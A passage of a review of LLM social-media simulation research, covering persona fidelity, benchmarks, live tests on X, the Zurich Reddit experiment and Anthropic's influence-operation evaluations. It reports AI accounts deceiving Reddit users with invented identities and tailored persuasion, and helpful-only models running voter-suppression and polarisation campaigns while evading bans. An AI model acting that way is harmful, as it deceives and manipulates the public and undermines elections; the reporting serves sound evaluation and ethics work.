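| BLEU, fine-tuned | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Length relative to the real text, prompted | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.14 | 1.96 |
| Length relative to the real text, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment correlation, prompted | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
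| Sentiment correlation, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The prompted model wrote English posts that were 63% too long. Fine-tuning corrected the length and brought the English replies much closer to the real ones, but the German replies remained poor. A low BLEU score may mean only that the wording differs. The sentiment score depends less on exact wording, but Münker and colleagues consider it unreliable for German because they measured it with tools trained on English.

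For the third task, the researchers trained a classifier on each user's history. Its F1 score, which balances missed replies against false alarms, was 0.978 in English and 0.703 in German. The English result probably makes the task look easier than it is. The researchers treated every unanswered post as one the user had chosen to ignore, although the user may never have seen it. They also reported the score of whichever version of the classifier did best on the test data. The score mostly reflects whether a post resembles those a user tends to answer, and is weaker evidence of whether the nurse would reply to post 17 after reading it.

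### When a persona becomes a caricature

An agent can also follow its persona too closely. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, built agents from 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. Each agent replied to posts that the real person had also answered, so the researchers could compare the two sets of replies. They used six models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and a large Mistral model. One prompt contained only a number for the person's political leaning, while the other contained their username, biography and 30 of their tweets.

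DeepSeek agents playing Republican-leaning users wrote pro-Republican replies about 45% of the time when given only the political leaning, and 95% of the time when also given the tweets. But for agents playing politically neutral users, adding the tweets reduced the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%.

The 95% figure may sound like a success, but real partisans don't campaign in every reply. Nudo and colleagues gave each reply a loss that measures its distance from the user's overall leaning:

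loss = |*C* − *s*| / 2

*C* is −1 for a left-leaning user, 0 for a neutral one and +1 for a right-leaning one, and *s* scores the reply on the same scale. The user's consistency is 1 minus the average loss. Suppose a right-leaning user writes ten replies, of which four support the Republicans, five are neutral and one supports the Democrats. The average loss is 0.35 and the consistency is 0.65. An agent that supports the Republicans in all ten replies has a consistency of 1, which is too high to be faithful to the real user. The larger Mistral and DeepSeek models were also too consistent when they had the tweets. Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the real users' politics.

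The agents exaggerated political symbols as well as opinions. About 87% of the human tweets had no emoji and 96% had no hashtag, whereas more than 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. The agents exaggerated more when simulating right-leaning users than left-leaning ones.

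Some agents also became ruder. An automated classifier rated about 5% of the human replies as toxic. Agents that knew only a political leaning wrote few toxic replies, but the Gemini models exceeded the human rate when given the tweets. The researchers also ranked each reply's toxicity against the 30 tweets in the prompt. A faithful agent's replies should average near the middle of that ranking, but nearly all the models' replies tended to be more toxic than that. An agent playing the nurse might similarly mention her bicycle in every reply and turn her dry humour into insults.

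Nudo and colleagues think models learn to overuse slogans and labels because these words are good predictors of the text around them, but they didn't test this explanation directly. The prompt, which told the model to let the biography guide its tone and priorities, may also be partly responsible, although the researchers doubt it. The 30 tweets all came from discussions of the election, and a person who knew someone only from those tweets might exaggerate too.

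A common check is whether a persona can be identified from an agent's writing, but caricature makes this check less informative. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 43 personas had written a text, using 145,090 posts and comments by agents. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing, so the agents did write differently depending on their persona. This doesn't show that they portrayed their personas accurately, because an agent that puts a bicycle in every post is easier to identify than one that behaves like the nurse.

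### What longer histories and fine-tuning add

Giving agents more information about the people they imitated had mixed results. In the Serbian study, more detailed personas barely helped, and the choice of model mattered more. In the election study, old tweets brought the agents' vocabulary and political side closer to the real users', but also encouraged the caricature.

A user's old posts may be more useful to a model than a written description of the user. Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, tested models that predict a user's comment. After fine-tuning, adding a generated biography did not help, because the models could infer the relevant information from the user's past behaviour. A tester who has a real nurse's old comments might therefore do better to supply those than to describe her character.

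Fine-tuning can also improve a comment's style while making its meaning worse. Schwager and colleagues found this in settings with little data, where fine-tuning brought length and sentence structure closer to those of real comments. An evaluation of style alone would miss the decline in meaning.

Interviews are another source of detail. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes earlier work in which agents built from interviews reproduced the survey answers of a thousand people. This is the highest fidelity reported in the paper's review of the field, but the same agents did worse in economic games where they had to interact. An agent that answers a questionnaire as the nurse would may still behave unlike her in an argument.

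### Matching a person, a population or an effect

Researchers disagree about whether agents resemble people partly because they have different ideas of what should match. A researcher may want an agent to act like a particular person, a group of agents to have the same averages as a population, or a simulation to predict the effect of a change.

| What should match | A question about the ambulance claim | Suitable evidence |
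|---|---|---|
| One person | Would this nurse share it? | Her own recorded reactions |
| A population's averages | What share of nurses would share it? | Survey results or platform totals |
| The effect of a change | How much less would nurses share it if it had a warning label? | An experiment with and without the label |

A group of agents can match the average behavior of the people it represents even if many of the agents don't behave like their own person. Suppose 60 of 100 nurses like a post, and so do 60 of the 100 agents that represent them. If the likes are spread randomly among the agents, each agent has a 52% chance of agreeing with its own nurse (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). In the worst case, only 20 of the 100 would agree.

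Agents can also predict each person as accurately as possible and still misrepresent the group. Suppose 100 nurses each have a 70% chance of liking a post, and nothing in their personas indicates who will like it. The best prediction for every nurse is "like", which will be right about 70% of the time. But if all 100 agents act on that prediction, every simulated nurse will like the post, while about 30 of the real nurses will not.

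A simulation can get the effect of a change right even if its averages are wrong. For example, a warning label might reduce sharing among real nurses from 30% to 20%. A simulation in which sharing falls from 60% to 50% has the right effect but the wrong levels. One in which sharing stays at 30% after the label is added has the right level without the label but misses the effect.

Some researchers specify whether they have tested agents against groups or individuals. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) compares the emotions of 537 personas with Facebook reactions grouped by age, gender and political affiliation. The paper describes this as a check on population-level patterns that doesn't validate individual emotional states. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* proposes a stricter test for individuals, in which a model is given a person's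 answers to some survey questions and must predict their answers to others.

A simulated population needs to match the real one in its variety as well as its average. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) compared data from 15 models with seven real surveys. When the models had little information about the people, they tended to reduce the variety of a real population to a few simple types. In such a simulation, all the nurses might support the cycle lane and all the taxi drivers might oppose it. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly describes models tending to act as an "average persona". This would be a serious problem for studies of polarisation or of small, vocal groups, where the people of most interest are far from the average.

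Researchers can recover some of the variety by using many personas. In *Social Agents*, presented at the ICLR conference, personas with different ages, values and interests each rated an advertisement, video or web page. Their combined ratings were closer to those of a real crowd than a single answer from the model was.

QUT, an Australian university, describes a study in *Nature*, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, that tested GPT-4 on 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The researchers gave the model descriptions of hypothetical people and the messages from each experiment, and it predicted many of the results well. QUT warns that predicting responses is different from understanding them, and that simulated respondents are not a direct substitute for people.

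### Testing a change to the feed

A social media experiment is harder to predict because users choose among many posts. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used OASIS, the simulator by Yang and colleagues, to compare ways of increasing engagement with verified news. Their 15,000 agents had names, ages, genders and education levels, and all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

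At each of 20 steps, an agent received a feed of 40 real tweets. The model read the whole feed in one call and returned all its actions together, choosing which posts to like, comment on or repost and which authors to follow. In four of the five conditions, the researchers replaced some of the tweets with news posts. The table shows the averages that their statistical model estimated:

| Feed | News engagements per step | News as a share of all actions |
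|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added, with celebrities shown as the authors | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added and moved to the first and third places | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues compared the added-news conditions with a 2024 field experiment on YouTube by Yu and colleagues, who had nudged the recommendation algorithm to show people more news. The participants watched about one more news video per active day than a control group. Since watching a video and liking a tweet are different actions, Li and colleagues compared the changes in percentage points:

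efficiency = increase in news as a share of engagement / increase in news as a share of the feed

For people on YouTube, this gives 16.29 / 11.99 = 1.36. For the agents, it gives 6.55 / 4.93 = 1.33 with two added posts and 10.98 / 9.86 = 1.11 with four. The effect therefore had the same direction in the simulation as in the field experiment, and with two added posts the efficiency was very close.

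However, an agent that chose posts at random would also do fairly well on this measure. If news took up an extra 5% of the feed, it would receive about an extra 5% of the random agent's actions, which is an efficiency of 1. The four-post result of 1.11 is closer to that value than to the human result. The match is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if the human result were further from 1.

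Moving news to the top of the feed had the largest effect, but this result is also the hardest to trust. When the feed was unchanged, 70% of the agents' actions went to the first three posts out of 40, and the top post received the same engagement whether or not it was news. Moving news to the top would therefore raise engagement with it even if the agents had no preference for news. People also favour posts near the top, but they scroll through a feed, while a model receives it as one long text and may give more weight to the beginning. Li and colleagues suggest separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. They found no comparable human experiment for moving news to the top or for the celebrity names.

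The researchers also excluded 1,165 agents that never did anything. Many real users read without reacting, so the remaining agents were probably more active than a real population. More of the excluded agents seem to have come from the unchanged feed, which ended with 2,447 agents, while every other condition ended with at least 2,827. The exclusions are unlikely to have created the effects, because the excluded agents had no engagement with news, and keeping them would have lowered the average most for the unchanged feed.

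### Did the model remember the experiment?

A simulation may reproduce a human result because that result was in the model's training data. Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark, published in August 2026, tests for this by changing the rules of well-known experiments so that the games no longer reward the famous result. It uses five games from economics and psychology rather than social media posts, and tests 12 open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

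In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rule so that the second player received 40 points for rejecting. A player who wants the most points should now reject anything below 40, while a model repeating the known result would still reject only offers below about a third.

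Only a version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model trained to reason, set its threshold at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorised boundary. Most of the other models didn't simply repeat the human result. Some moved their threshold partway or in the wrong direction, and Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10 when it could have had 40. Failing to follow the new rules is therefore weak evidence of memorisation by itself.

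In the naming game, pairs of agents try to choose the same name from a list, and a convention may emerge across the group. Groups of agents formed one with ten of the 12 models, as groups of people do. But all the agents in a group ran on the same model and tended to choose the same names from the start, so they had less to negotiate. When each agent received the list in a different order, groups running on seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. A social media simulation could have the same problem. If every agent starts using one hashtag, it may have spread between accounts or just be the one the model tends to choose.

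SILICA also includes agents that match people at first and then diverge. In its public goods game, four players decide over ten rounds how much to put into a shared pool. People usually start by contributing about half their points and then contribute less. Eight of 11 models started close to the human level, but none finished close to it, and seven contributed more at the end than at the beginning. Letting players punish each other usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare.

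Listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. Only eight of 71 comparisons showed a reliable change when the same information was presented differently, but a researcher can't know in advance which changes in presentation will matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues for checking whether results hold up under such changes.

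Bin Tareaf concludes that current simulations support little more than exploratory claims. That conclusion is well supported for these models and games, but it may be too pessimistic about the leading models of late 2026, which are much larger and weren't tested in the benchmark.

### The dispute over validation

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) relates these problems to older work on agent-based models, which social scientists have built since the 1970s. In these models, simple simulated people follow rules and interact. Critics complained mainly that the simulated people were too simple and that researchers rarely checked the results against reality. Language models seem to address the first complaint, because their agents can talk, remember and argue.

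Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make the second problem worse. A researcher can read the rules of an older model, but can't easily find out why a language model produced a particular reply. The same prompt can produce different behaviour, and the model's output may stereotype the group it is supposed to represent. It may also repeat the results of published research, such as the many papers on echo chambers.

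The two researchers don't demand that a simulation copy everything about the world. Their standard is operational validity, which means that a simulation is accurate enough for its intended purpose. They suggest three minimum requirements:

- The check should concern the same mechanism or outcome as the study.
- The evidence should come from human data or from experiments with benchmarks set in advance.
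- The result should hold up over several runs and, where possible, under small changes.

By this standard, realistic writing is poor evidence for a simulation of how a feed algorithm affects users. Comparing how people and agents share posts or form connections would be better. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether behaviour seemed believable or resembled a familiar social pattern. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, but often for something other than what the simulation was meant to explain. Only one person classified the studies, and the search ended in March 2025, so the general pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

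Researchers who use simulations can reasonably reply that agents don't have to replace human participants to be useful. Li and colleagues agree that agents can't replace them, and describe their simulation as a "sandbox" for developing hypotheses and choosing what to test. For example, a platform with 20 ideas for improving its feed may be able to afford only two field experiments. A simulation could help it choose which ideas to test if it ranks them better than the designers would by guessing, even if it can't predict exactly how many people will click. An error that affects every condition equally won't change the ranking. The match with the YouTube experiment and GPT-4's success at predicting experimental results both give some reason to think this could work.

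I find this reply convincing as a defence of using simulations to choose experiments. It also fits Larooij and Törnberg's standard, since a tool for narrowing down ideas needs less accuracy than a tool for setting policy. But the ranking still needs checking, because some errors affect one condition much more than the others. For instance, the agents' attention to the top of the feed mostly benefits the idea of moving news there. Simulations can also reject good ideas, and researchers are unlikely to notice if they never test the ideas that ranked low. Li and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which researchers first generate predictions with the simulation and then check those predictions in an experiment with people.

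*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* takes the middle position that researchers should match the strength of their claims to the validation they have done. Münker and colleagues suggest doing this by measuring separately how well the agents imitate users and how well the software imitates the platform's ranking, then reporting both errors alongside any finding. They also recommend running the simulation only in the setting where it has been validated, since an agent that imitates English-speaking users fairly well may do badly in German.

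Thorough validation creates a privacy problem, however. To show that agents behave like real users, researchers need detailed records of real users, who may never have agreed to be imitated. Münker and colleagues used public posts from people who hadn't given explicit consent, so they decided not to release the data or the models of individual users. This protects those people but makes the results harder for others to check.

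## What do tests on live accounts add?

A live test puts agents on a real social network, where the platform's own algorithm ranks what they see and real users can respond. Social Arena uses live tests to compare models. Researchers at MIT and Carnegie Mellon used agents to study X's algorithm, and a team at the University of Zurich studied whether AI-written comments could change Reddit users' minds.

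### Social Arena

Arcada Labs, a San Francisco startup, opened Social Arena on 15 January 2026. It gave one X account each to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. All five agents have the same system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. According to The Decoder, each agent goes through the same cycle every hour:

1. The agent checks current trends and reviews how its earlier posts did.
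2. It researches material to write about.
3. It decides whether to post, reply, like or share.
4. The software updates the agent's engagement figures, so that it can adjust its approach in the next cycle.

Arcada says it doesn't tell the agents to chase viral posts, but an agent that sees its own views and likes every hour may do so anyway. Arcada says its broader aim is to engineer "evolutionary pressure for AI to become autonomous in the real world".

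In the early standings, Claude Opus 4.5 led with about 86,000 views and GPT-5.2 had about 83,000, with the others far behind. Grok 4.1 had the most followers, but only 76. The agents had also settled on different subjects. Grok posted about Elon Musk and space travel, Claude about sport, Gemini about technical AI topics and GPT-5.2 about animal behaviour.

These figures are weak evidence of which model is most skilled. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 was about 4%, which one popular post could produce. Each model has only one account, so nobody knows how much two accounts running the same model would differ. Early luck can also last, because an account that gains followers in its first week has a larger audience for its later posts.

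Most of the views probably came from people who didn't follow the accounts. Claude had at most 76 followers, and even if each had seen 500 of its posts, they would account for fewer than half of its views. The rest must have come through recommendations, searches or other people's threads, so the score depends heavily on X's ranking. X and Grok have the same owner. There is no evidence that the ranking favoured Grok, but outsiders could not easily rule it out.

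Some people may have followed the accounts because a contest between five AI models is a novelty. News coverage brings more such visitors, and the totals are so small that 20 of them could change the ranking. A fairer contest would give each model many accounts, start them at random times, limit how often they post and report the median number of views per post.

The small followings are more informative than the ranking. They suggest that an agent from late 2025 could post for weeks without help and still attract very little interest. But the contest had no human accounts for comparison, and a new account run by a person might have done no better.

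### An audit of X's algorithm

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used a single model, GPT-4o, to study the platform rather than the model. They wanted to know what X shows to different kinds of people. X has two main feeds. "Following" shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, while "For You" shows posts chosen by an algorithm, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow.

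The researchers created 14 personas from US census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of American political views. One was a Hispanic man in Arizona, aged between 30 and 49, whom Pew would class as "Ambivalent Right". Each agent first chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions. It then browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, dividing its sessions equally between the two feeds. For each post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, but the agents never wrote anything.

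The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, beginning on the day of the US presidential election. The researchers planned 1,120 agents, 80 for each persona, and the paper's abstract reports that number. But many accounts failed verification when the researchers created them, and only 826 ran, according to an appendix. Half of those were active for 12 days or fewer. The agents recorded 243,259 reactions to posts.

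#### Why the persona stays fixed

A real 25-year-old and a real 65-year-old usually behave differently on X. If their feeds differ, the algorithm may be responding to their ages or to what they click on. With agents, a researcher can change the age on the profile and keep the behaviour the same.

Morosini and colleagues divided each persona's accounts randomly into four groups. One group had a profile that matched the persona. In each of the others, the researchers changed one thing that X could observe or infer: the location, the age or the gender. GPT-4o received the original persona in all four groups, so the man in Arizona might have a woman's display name but would still choose posts as before. For persona *p* and profile change *k*, the effect is:

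τ(*p*, *k*) = E[*Y* | *C* = *k*, π(*p*)] − E[*Y* | *C* = 0, π(*p*)]

Here *Y* is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, E means its average, *C* is the profile (0 if unchanged), and π(*p*) is how the persona behaves. If GPT-4o imitates the man badly, it does so equally in both groups, so much of the error cancels out. The agents therefore only need to behave consistently, and realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds. They don't have to imitate people faithfully, which matters because such imitations often fail.

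#### What the feeds contained

To compare the two feeds, the researchers calculated how much more common each type of post was in For You:

amplification = (share of For You / share of Following − 1) × 100%

The table gives their results. The For You shares are approximate and follow from the other two figures.

| Type of post | Share of Following | Share of For You | Amplification (95% interval) |
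|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% (+9.1 to +19.8) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% (+15.8 to +31.9) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (−14.6 to +2.1) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% (+14.4 to +69.7) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% (+23.7 to +41.6) |

The percentages in the last column can make the differences sound larger than they are. The For You feed had 39% more toxic posts, or about 15 more in every 1,000.

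Right-leaning posts were more common in For You for both left-leaning personas (+22.3%) and right-leaning ones (+24.5%). An algorithm that only gave people more of what they agreed with wouldn't produce the increase for left-leaning personas. Left-leaning posts were 17.0% less common in For You for right-leaning personas and about equally common in both feeds for left-leaning ones. The largest difference was in toxic posts, which For You amplified by 80.3% for left-leaning personas, with no clear change for right-leaning ones.

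That comparison relies on only eight left-leaning personas and six right-leaning ones, so the published intervals are probably too narrow. The Following feed is also not a neutral baseline, because GPT-4o chose the initial accounts to follow from X's suggestions, and the agents followed only 13 more accounts during the whole experiment.

Changing the profile had little effect on average. Of 18 average effects, two were statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. Joint tests also found some effect on all six outcomes (the five above and posts by authors with large followings). The same change may therefore have pushed different personas' feeds in opposite directions. The researchers call this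 part exploratory, and each group had about 15 of the 826 accounts on average.

In the location test, one persona moved from one Californian city to another, although the experiment's location signal distinguished only between states. X should not have been able to detect this move, so any effect for that persona would show how much the results vary by chance. The analysis did not use this check.

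#### The instruction to react

The researchers prompted agents to like a post, follow its author or read its replies at least once every five posts, to give the algorithm enough activity to learn from. But GPT-4o judged each post separately and had no record of its earlier choices, so it couldn't track whether it had met this minimum. It reacted to about 63% of posts, which is more than three times the minimum and far more than most people react to. It opened the replies to 57% of posts and liked 6%.

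This could have changed what X showed the agents. An agent playing a progressive user might open the replies under an insulting post to see whether anyone objected. If X treats that as interest, it will show the account more insults, and part of the 80.3% figure for left-leaning personas would result from the prompt.

Results from each account's first day are some evidence against this explanation, because X had little behaviour to learn from by then. The For You feed already amplified toxic posts by 37.9% and polarising posts by 48.4% that day, so the instruction is unlikely to have created the overall pattern. But the first-day results don't separate left-leaning from right-leaning personas, which leaves the gap between them more doubtful. Running half the accounts without the instruction would have shown how much it mattered.

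The instruction is a smaller problem for the profile comparisons, because all four groups received it and reacted at almost the same rate, from 62.5% to 63.7%.

### The Zurich experiment

According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the Zurich team ran its accounts on r/changemyview, the Reddit debating forum, between November 2024 and March 2025. Readers didn't know that AI had written the comments. Human review meant the accounts weren't fully autonomous, but the experiment is still the best-known case of research on AI-written persuasion involving people who hadn't agreed to take part.

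The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. A delta is a symbol that a poster awards to a commenter who has changed their view. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, claimed that the accounts had been three to six times as persuasive as human commenters.

Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be by itself. The software chose the best of 16 drafts, and some accounts gained credibility from invented life stories. Reddit's spam filters also eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Shadowbanning hides an account's posts from other users without telling its owner, so the hidden comments can't persuade anyone.

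#### Objections and defence

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. In April 2025 the moderators informed the forum, which had 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). They objected mainly that nobody had consented. People had come to argue with other people, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

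The moderators also objected to the methods. Their notice listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model had guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts, and the first model had used these guesses to adapt its argument.

The researchers replied that people would have behaved differently if they had known about the experiment. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rule on AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said that they had reviewed every comment and that a university ethics committee had approved the study.

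The university at first defended that approval, although the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university then said the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had carried out the study, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

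The researchers were right that readers may well judge a comment differently if they know it comes from an AI. But this doesn't explain why an account had to pose as a rape victim, or why the researchers couldn't first ask the moderators, who said they had helped more than a dozen research teams before. Researchers could also recruit volunteers for several weeks of debate, tell them that some of the other participants may be AI, and reveal which ones at the end. The volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary users, but they would have agreed to take part.

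The moderators cited an OpenAI test on an offline archive of the forum as an acceptable alternative. Such a test can measure how persuasive raters find a reply but, like any test on a stored feed, it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

### Platform rules and disclosure laws

Twitter (now X) changed its developer policy in March 2020 to require developers to indicate clearly when an account was a bot and who ran it, according to Engadget's *Twitter's new rules require labels for 'high-quality' bots* (2020). X still requires this. X's *About automated account labels* describes a profile label that links the automated account to one run by a person. X's *Authenticity* policy (2025) also requires accounts to be "genuine and transparent" about their source and identity.

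X's *Automation rules* (2026), last updated in April 2026, set different conditions for each action:

| Automated action | X's rule |
|---|---|
| Posting | Allowed for information, entertainment or novelty, but not about trending topics |
| Replying | Only to people who have indicated that they want a reply; an AI reply bot also needs X's written approval in advance |
| Liking | Not allowed |
| Following | Not allowed in a bulk, aggressive or indiscriminate way |
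| Any action that works by scripting the website | Not allowed, and may lead to permanent suspension |

Under these rules, the nurse in the cycle-lane example couldn't reply to post 17 on the real X. The post's author never asked to hear from her, and finding the post by searching for ambulances and the lane isn't a sufficient reason to reply. An invented nurse would also have trouble meeting the authenticity policy. She could follow the council account if her account had a label and used X's official interface for software.

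Both studies on X included actions that X's current rules prohibit or restrict. Social Arena's agents can like posts, and they check trends before deciding what to write. The audit's accounts liked 14,095 posts through scripts that operated the website. Morosini and colleagues cite a 2018 US court decision in support of such research and say they worked with a law clinic. That case concerned criminal law, so it doesn't prevent a platform from suspending researchers' accounts.

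X has also made enforcement stricter. In July 2026 it removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, according to *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026). In October it began checking whether humans run suspect profiles (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026). In November it was testing automatic labels for posts that AI may have written (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026).

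Disclosure laws are narrower than X's rules. California's bot law, in effect since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An experiment like Zurich's would probably fall outside it, because the accounts weren't selling anything and most of the debates weren't about how to vote.

The European Union's AI Act is broader. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026, well after the Zurich experiment ended.

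### When a live test is worth the cost

A live test can measure how the platform itself behaves. OASIS could not have shown that X amplified right-leaning posts for left-leaning users, because OASIS uses a ranking algorithm that its own developers wrote. A live test can also record what people do for their own reasons. A delta comes from someone who held the opinion and chose to say it had changed, while a rater judging an archived reply has nothing at stake.

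The main scientific drawback of tests on live accounts is that nobody can repeat them under the same conditions. Morosini and colleagues saved the posts their agents saw along with every reaction, so other researchers could reanalyse the data if they had access to it. But those researchers couldn't use the November 2024 algorithm to select new posts. An audit today would encounter a different algorithm and stricter checks on automated accounts, so a different result wouldn't show that the first one was wrong. Running many accounts at once reduces the effect of chance variation, but it doesn't correct for changes over time.

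The risk to bystanders depends mostly on what the agents are allowed to do. In the audit, agents liked real users' posts, which falsely signaled that people had enjoyed them, but they gave only about 17 likes per account and wrote nothing. The researchers' ethics board exempted the study from full review. The researchers note that letting agents write posts would require much more careful oversight. In Zurich, strangers shared their views with accounts that had invented histories.

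Audits in which agents only read and react are the easiest live tests to justify, because they provide evidence that simulations can't and affect other users very little. For tests that involve writing, researchers can start on a simulated platform and then move to volunteers or labelled accounts. A label changes what the test measures. If the agent posing as a nurse were labelled as automated, its reply could no longer show whether people mistake it for a nurse, but it could show whether they accept a correction from a declared bot. X requires the label anyway, so the second result may be more useful for an agent that someone intends to use openly.

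## Can a model run a deceptive campaign by itself?

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to change opinion or behaviour, often through fake accounts. Running one normally takes a team to study the audience, keep the fake personas consistent, write the posts and adapt when a platform intervenes. A model that could do all of this alone would make such operations much cheaper.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has tested whether its models can run a deceptive campaign by themselves, using simulated platforms and versions of the models that rarely refuse. In September, the best of these versions earned about nine-tenths of the available points. However, other Claude models simulated the people it was trying to influence, so the test can't show whether a campaign would persuade real people. The fully trained models refused to take part.

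### The first version of the test

The test first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic had already tested how its models respond when a simulated user asks, over several messages, for help with a deceptive campaign. Anthropic says this was the first time it had tested whether a model could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting.

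The model received tools for operating accounts on imitation social media platforms, where moderators and opposing accounts got in its way. There were two scenarios, which Anthropic has kept in every later version:

- **Voter suppression:** a hypothetical user tells the model to imitate a grassroots movement and reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate.
- **Domestic polarisation:** the user tells the model to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages.

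Anthropic ran the test on helpful-only models, which have had less of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses at the first step scores about zero, however capable it is.

Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and the score was the average share that a model met.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
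| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria in one scenario and 29 in the other. Anthropic concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction for most steps, because it was poor at managing personas and networks of accounts, coordinating their posts, and manipulating people at scale. Independent evaluators reached consistent results.

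The percentages alone wouldn't have justified that conclusion, because it also matters which criteria a model misses. A model that meets 60% of them might need only occasional help, or it might fail at something without which the campaign would collapse in the first week.

### The revised test

Anthropic made the test harder in July, explaining in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that real platforms' defences and real operators' methods had both become more sophisticated. It changed four things:

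- **The platforms** became more realistic. Accounts take more work to set up, the model can read replies to its posts, and the person who ordered the campaign may change its objective partway through.
- **The difficulty levels** now depend on the size of the operation. The three levels differ in the number of personas, the choice of platforms and the length of the campaign. Previously they had differed in how much the platforms resisted.
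- **The rubric** became more objective and consistent, according to Anthropic.
- **The number of runs** at each level rose from three to eight.

A run simulates a campaign lasting several weeks. The model creates or acquires accounts, posts from them and tracks how the posts perform. Meanwhile, the software bans some accounts and limits how fast others can act, which tests whether the model can keep the campaign going.

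Anthropic runs each model eight times at each of three levels in two scenarios, for a total of 48 runs. It publishes the median score of the eight runs at the hardest level, out of 32 points. These scores can't be compared with the April percentages, because the platforms, the criteria and the type of average differ. But Anthropic reran three earlier models under the new method, so the scores in the next table can be compared with one another.

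The top row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. The two are the same model with different safeguards.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
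| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

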